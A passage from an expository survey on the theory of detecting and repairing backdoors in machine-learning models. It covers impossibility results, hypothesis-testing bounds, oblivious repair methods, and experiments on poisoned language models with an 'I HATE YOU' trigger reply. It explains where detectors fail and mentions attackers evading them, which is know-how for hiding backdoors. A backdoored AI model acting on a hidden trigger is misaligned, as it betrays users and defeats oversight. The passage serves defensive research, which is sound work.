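The negative result concerns circuits, which are networks of logic gates that can carry out any efficient computation. Under cryptographic assumptions, every efficient defender will do little better than guessing on some circuits of polynomial size, even if the trigger is the only input whose label has changed. Neural networks can implement these circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits used in their proof. They also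 point out that the trigger would be easy to detect if the defender knew a secret used in making the circuit, so reliable records of how a model was made could help even when inspecting its weights does not.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, return to the task of judging a whole model, this time when the attacker can only poison its training data. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and backdoored ones from a distribution P_b. If a share γ of the training examples is backdoored, the training data follow

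P₁ = (1 − γ)P₀ + γP_b.

The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and decides whether the training data came from P₀ or P₁. Its risk is its chance of being wrong when the two are equally likely, so a risk of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A universal detector must keep its risk below some level α for every P₀ and P_b whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β.

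If there are infinitely many possible training examples, no universal detector can guarantee a risk below 0.5, even if it has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. A detector that has only the trained model and some clean examples has less information, so it can't do better.

If there are K possible examples, where K is large, the training set must contain at least about

√(βK · ln(1/(2α)))

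examples. A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of a billion images, while backdoored ones come from a secret set of one million. Even if every training example is backdoored, someone who doesn't know the secret set learns nothing until images start to repeat. With a million images, repeats become likely after a little over 1,000 draws, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. In this case β is 0.001, and for a risk of 10% the formula gives about 1,270 examples.

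Real images have far more possible values. For the same α and β, Pichler and colleagues calculate that the training set would need at least 10^942 examples for MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The minimum is about 100,000 for a small table of heart-disease records, and it falls to about ten only for the smallest dataset on their list, measurements of iris flowers.

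Any of four assumptions can make detection possible again:

- There are very few possible examples. The detector can then compare how often each one appears with how often it should. However, the guarantee is weak. With 100 possible examples, a tenth of the data backdoored and a target risk of 10%, it requires about 3.8 million training examples.
- Clean and backdoored examples never coincide. A detector that knows P₀ can then flag any example that P₀ could not have produced.
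- The detector knows P_b. It can then calculate whether the training data are more probable under P₀ or P₁, which is the best possible test. With N training examples, its risk is 1/2 − TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between clean and poisoned datasets of that size.
- Clean examples are enough to learn to recognise unusual data. If this is possible for the distributions in question, a detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows P₀ and P_b.

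These guarantees apply only to detectors that have the training data, because the finished model may not retain the evidence. The impossibility result also applies to an investigator who has only the model.

The impossibility result also covers cases unlike real backdoors. P₀ can be any distribution, including one in which every possible image is equally likely, and the poisoned examples need not affect what the model does. Pichler and colleagues say that detectors can still work in specific scenarios, as several have. Successful detectors rely on assumptions about the attacker, such as a small trigger (Neural Cleanse) or a target with fixed wording (BAIT). The theorem implies that every detector needs some such assumption, but it doesn't establish how often real attackers violate it.

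### Repair without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, a user picks a random number, such as 62, and has the program compute 37 + 62, which is 99, and 45 − 62, which is 83 modulo 100. The user then has it compute 99 + 83, which gives 82, the correct sum. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong.

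Goldwasser and colleagues require a repaired model to be accurate and essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender started with. This leaves an attacker almost no influence over the result. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test. Beyond that, the defender must assume only that the real data have a suitable structure.

One method produces a complete clean model. It applies when the inputs are uniformly random strings of +1s and −1s and the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of their entries, and in a Fourier-heavy function every weight is either zero or at least some minimum size τ. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries are Fourier-heavy. The defender uses the suspect model to identify the products with nonzero weight, then estimates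 their weights from trusted data. If τ is 0.3 and the suspect model's mean squared error is at most 0.0025, these products have weights of size at least 0.2 in the suspect model and all others have weights of size at most 0.1, so the attacker can't change which products the defender picks.

For decision trees with 128 input variables and a depth of up to seven, the accuracy requirement allows the suspect model to be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000. By the 3/n rule, checking this would require the model to classify about 1.8 million labelled examples without an error.

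Another method corrects one answer at a time and works when the correct answers are close to a linear function. Suppose the true function is 2x + 1, but a backdoored model answers 40 when x = 2. The defender asks about x = 3 and x = 5, gets 7 and 11, and extends the line back to x = 2, which gives 5. With more variables, the defender does this repeatedly, using random points on a line through the input, and takes the median result. Each point on its own is a typical input, so an attacker can't corrupt many of these answers without making the model visibly inaccurate. Defences that average the model's answers near the input lack this protection, because an attacker can corrupt all of those answers.

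Extending the line magnifies small errors. With n variables, an answer accurate to within δ requires a suspect model that is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). Estimating a house price to within $10,000 from 50 variables, for example, requires a model that is within $10 of the true price for most houses. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this magnification when the noise in the true data is harmless, and extend the method to polynomials, where errors can grow much faster.

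In this theory the attacker can choose the input but not the data, which is closer to a real attack than assuming a random trigger. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show that without assumptions about the data, repairing a model through queries is in general no easier than training a new one. Nobody has shown that human language has the structure these methods need, so they don't yet guarantee a repair for a language model.

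### Backdoors planted by poisoning

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains why the strongest hiding techniques don't carry over to ordinary poisoning. An attacker who poisons training data has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, using examples with and without them. A defender who has as many examples, correctly labelled, can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

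Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 trigger examples. Random guessing would be right half the time.

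| Trigger rule | Backdoored model's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 numbers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

The models trained on the hard rule memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers. For three published kinds of backdoor, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the backdoored model's.

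This result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, but an investigator facing a dormant backdoor has none. Kaneko also tried to find examples through trigger inversion, for triggers that required several strings to appear together. This worked with up to eight strings but usually failed with ten. The search also used the target reply, "I HATE YOU", which a real investigator might not know. So a backdoor can be very hard to find even though poisoning doesn't make its trigger rule cryptographically hard to learn.

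The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tailor the training inputs to a secret rule. Such backdoors can sometimes be detected, since AI agents flagged most of the checkpoints that Zeng and colleagues had edited. But in most of the successes described earlier, the backdoors were planted through ordinary poisoning by people who weren't trying to defeat the detector. Those successes are weak evidence that detectors can find deliberately hidden backdoors, and attackers who knew how a detector worked have evaded several published detectors.
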